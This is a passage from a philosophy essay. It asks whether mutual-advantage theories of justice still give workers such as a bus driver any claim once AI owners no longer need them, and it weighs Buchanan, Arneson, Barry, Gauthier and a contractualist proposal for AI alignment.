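If they need a share of 0.2 and b is 0.63, the weight must be at least 0.24 when κ is 1, 0.76 when κ is 10, and 0.97 when κ is 100. The better the AI, the more output he gives up for each unit of land or energy he leaves to others.

An owner who values money as the ten gamblers do is very different. If he has 1,000 and gives 10 to a driver who has nothing, he loses about 0.16 in value and she gains 3.16. He will give it if her welfare matters at least about a twentieth as much to him as his own. If he has a million, a six-hundredth is enough. So an owner who values each extra unit of wealth less as he gets richer would need only modest kindness to share.

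Competition creates another problem. Mohseni shows that if AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep, those that leave nothing for humans spread at the expense of those that leave something, unless somebody penalises them enough. The argument seems to apply equally to owners. If a generous owner gives away 20% of his resources in each round of investment and a mean one gives nothing, then after ten rounds the generous owner will have about 11% as much as his rival. To prevent this, the expected penalty for meanness has to be at least 20%. If a mean owner loses half of his resources when caught, somebody has to catch him at least 40% of the time.

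An owner can also care about the driver without recognising that she has any claim on him. He could be fond of her, send her food every week, and still take her field because he is sure she would be happier in a flat. If she objects, he is free to ignore her.

### Who decides what counts as a contribution?

All of these defences start from what the driver can offer. Buchanan has also argued that people partly decide what others can offer when they choose how to cooperate. He developed the argument with Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler in *From Chance to Choice* (2000), a book on genetics and justice. According to Arneson's *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?*, they begin from Wikler's observation that whether somebody counts as able or disabled depends on how well her traits match the existing scheme of cooperation. People design these schemes and can change them.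 Any scheme they choose may exclude some people, so the choice itself raises a question of justice.

The argument applies directly to AI. A bus company could buy a system that helps drivers avoid accidents or one that replaces them. If the company replaces them and then says they have nothing to contribute, it is appealing to a fact it helped create. Mutual-advantage theory is poorly suited to judging this choice, because people who can do without a driver will compare schemes by what they themselves would gain, and she can object effectively only while they still need her.

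Buchanan and his co-authors think people also have a legitimate interest in the most productive scheme in which they can take part, so they don't conclude that everyone must always choose the most inclusive one. The book compares an inclusive society to a family that plays only card games a small child can follow, which the adults would soon find boring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a society can play many games at once. Some can be open to everyone, and people can adapt others without spoiling them.

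Arneson thinks Buchanan and his co-authors have not found a new problem, because dividing benefits fairly already means comparing schemes and asking which would produce greater benefits or a fairer division. He adds that societies usually settle inclusion piece by piece, with one rule about voting and another about jobs. He would choose whatever does most for people's well-being, giving extra weight to the worst off.

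A simple case shows why this is attractive. Suppose driver-assistance systems would give the owner 60 and the driver 30, while driverless buses would give the owner 200 and the driver nothing. Banning driverless buses would be wasteful, and the driver doesn't need to keep a pointless job to be treated fairly. If the owner used driverless buses and paid the driver 40, the owner would have 160 left, and both would be better off than with the assistance systems.

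Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, reach a compatible conclusion. They argue that people could find income, skill, community and meaning outside work, provided that something like a basic income replaced their wages. Contributing to society would be harder to replace, but they think it would matter less once people no longer depended on one another's work. If they are right, it would be odd to keep contribution as the test of who has a claim after machines had made most contributions unnecessary. (They expect one kind of work to remain, which is giving emotional care to children and old people. This would keep many people useful to one another, though not necessarily to the owners.)

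Arneson is right about what a fair division would look like, but Buchanan's argument shows that the choice of scheme affects whether the driver can insist on her share, as well as how large it is. With the assistance systems, she can refuse to work if the owner cuts her pay. With driverless buses, she can't do anything if he stops paying the 40. Anyone who defends automating jobs and compensating the workers has to explain what will ensure that the payments continue.

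### What the driver could reasonably reject

Barry's test gives a much simpler answer because it doesn't depend on what the driver can offer. Suppose one person has won the 1,000, and the other nine need 20 each to live. He proposes to keep everything, and they object that they will starve. Giving them the 180 they need would leave him with 820, and the value of his money to him would fall from 31.6 to 28.6. His complaint is trivial compared with theirs, so they can reasonably reject his rule, and he can't reasonably reject one that requires him to give them what they need.

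He might say that he built the machines and took the risks. That may justify giving him more than an equal share of 100, but it is a poor reason to let nine people starve. As with C, the test is clearer about the minimum than about the right amount.

The driver could also reject a rule that lets the owners take her field whenever they have a use for it, because they could offer to buy it and, if she refused, build somewhere else. She could object even to a scheme that kept her well fed if it left her entirely dependent on the owners' goodwill. Barry thinks that people are more likely to reach just terms when they have equal power, so she has a reason to object to losing her power even if nobody has mistreated her yet, and to demand institutions that the owners can't shut down at will.

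### Who counts in a simulated bargain

Designers of AI systems face a version of the same question. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should handle conflicts of interest by approximating the agreements that the people involved would reach, sometimes by simulating the bargain. They call this contractualism, but their main version is closer to Gauthier's, since they define a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents join because each expects to do better than with their best outside option.

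In one formalisation, the AI looks for the arrangement that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have without cooperation. If A and B are the only parties, they gain 20 each, and the product is 400. If C is also a party, any arrangement that gives C nothing has a product of zero, and the best arrangement gives all three 13.3 each. Levine and colleagues multiply the gains of all "affected agents", which would include C if refusing C food counts as affecting C. The formula doesn't define who is affected, so the designers have to decide.

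Being on the list wouldn't be enough to help the driver. The owners' baseline is everything their machines produce, so they would lose whatever she gained, and no arrangement would make them all better off. A designer who wanted to protect her would have to change the baseline or use a different test, such as whether anyone could reasonably reject the arrangement.

### A refutation, a consequence or a prediction

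One could take all this as a refutation of the theory. If justice is mutual advantage, the driver loses her claims on the owners when their machines become good enough, even though her needs and her willingness to work haven't changed. If it would be unjust to let her starve beside a full warehouse, or to take her field, then the theory is false. Critics have long made this argument about people with severe disabilities. Some contractarians treat them as a marginal case, but that is much harder to do with nearly everyone. This is a strong objection to mutual advantage as a complete account of justice, though the theory may still correctly describe fair dealing between people who need each other.

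A committed contractarian could instead accept the consequence and say that justice exists only between people who can benefit one another, and that our confidence in the driver's claims is left over from a time when everyone needed everyone else. This is consistent, but it relies on a demanding standard for justifying principles. Buchanan points out that Gauthier's view of justification requires principles of justice to be acceptable even to the people who benefit most from injustice, which he finds extremely implausible. By the same standard, the owners can't justify their exclusive control of the machines to the driver, because she gains nothing by accepting it. This contractarian therefore has to give up the idea that, as far as she is concerned, the owners are entitled to what they have.

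The theory could also be a prediction about how powerful people will behave, without implying that they behave justly. Charles Mills and Carole Pateman already use contracts in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they describe historical agreements that established and maintained white supremacy and male dominance. They use the idea of a contract to explain these arrangements and condemn them.

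The theory is too simple as a prediction. In dictator-game experiments, most people who controlled the money gave some to recipients who could not refuse the split, and many countries support people with severe disabilities who have never worked. But many voters in those countries care about a disabled relative or fear becoming disabled themselves, and their governments still need those voters. A more careful prediction is that as the powerful need people less, support for those people becomes less reliable and depends more on what the powerful happen to care about and whom they have to answer to.

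This prediction is compatible with the refutation. Someone can hold that the driver has a claim of justice whatever she can offer, and also expect the owners to ignore it if nothing makes them listen. Someone who accepts the consequence, by contrast, treats the fact that nobody has to listen to her as a reason to think she has no claim.
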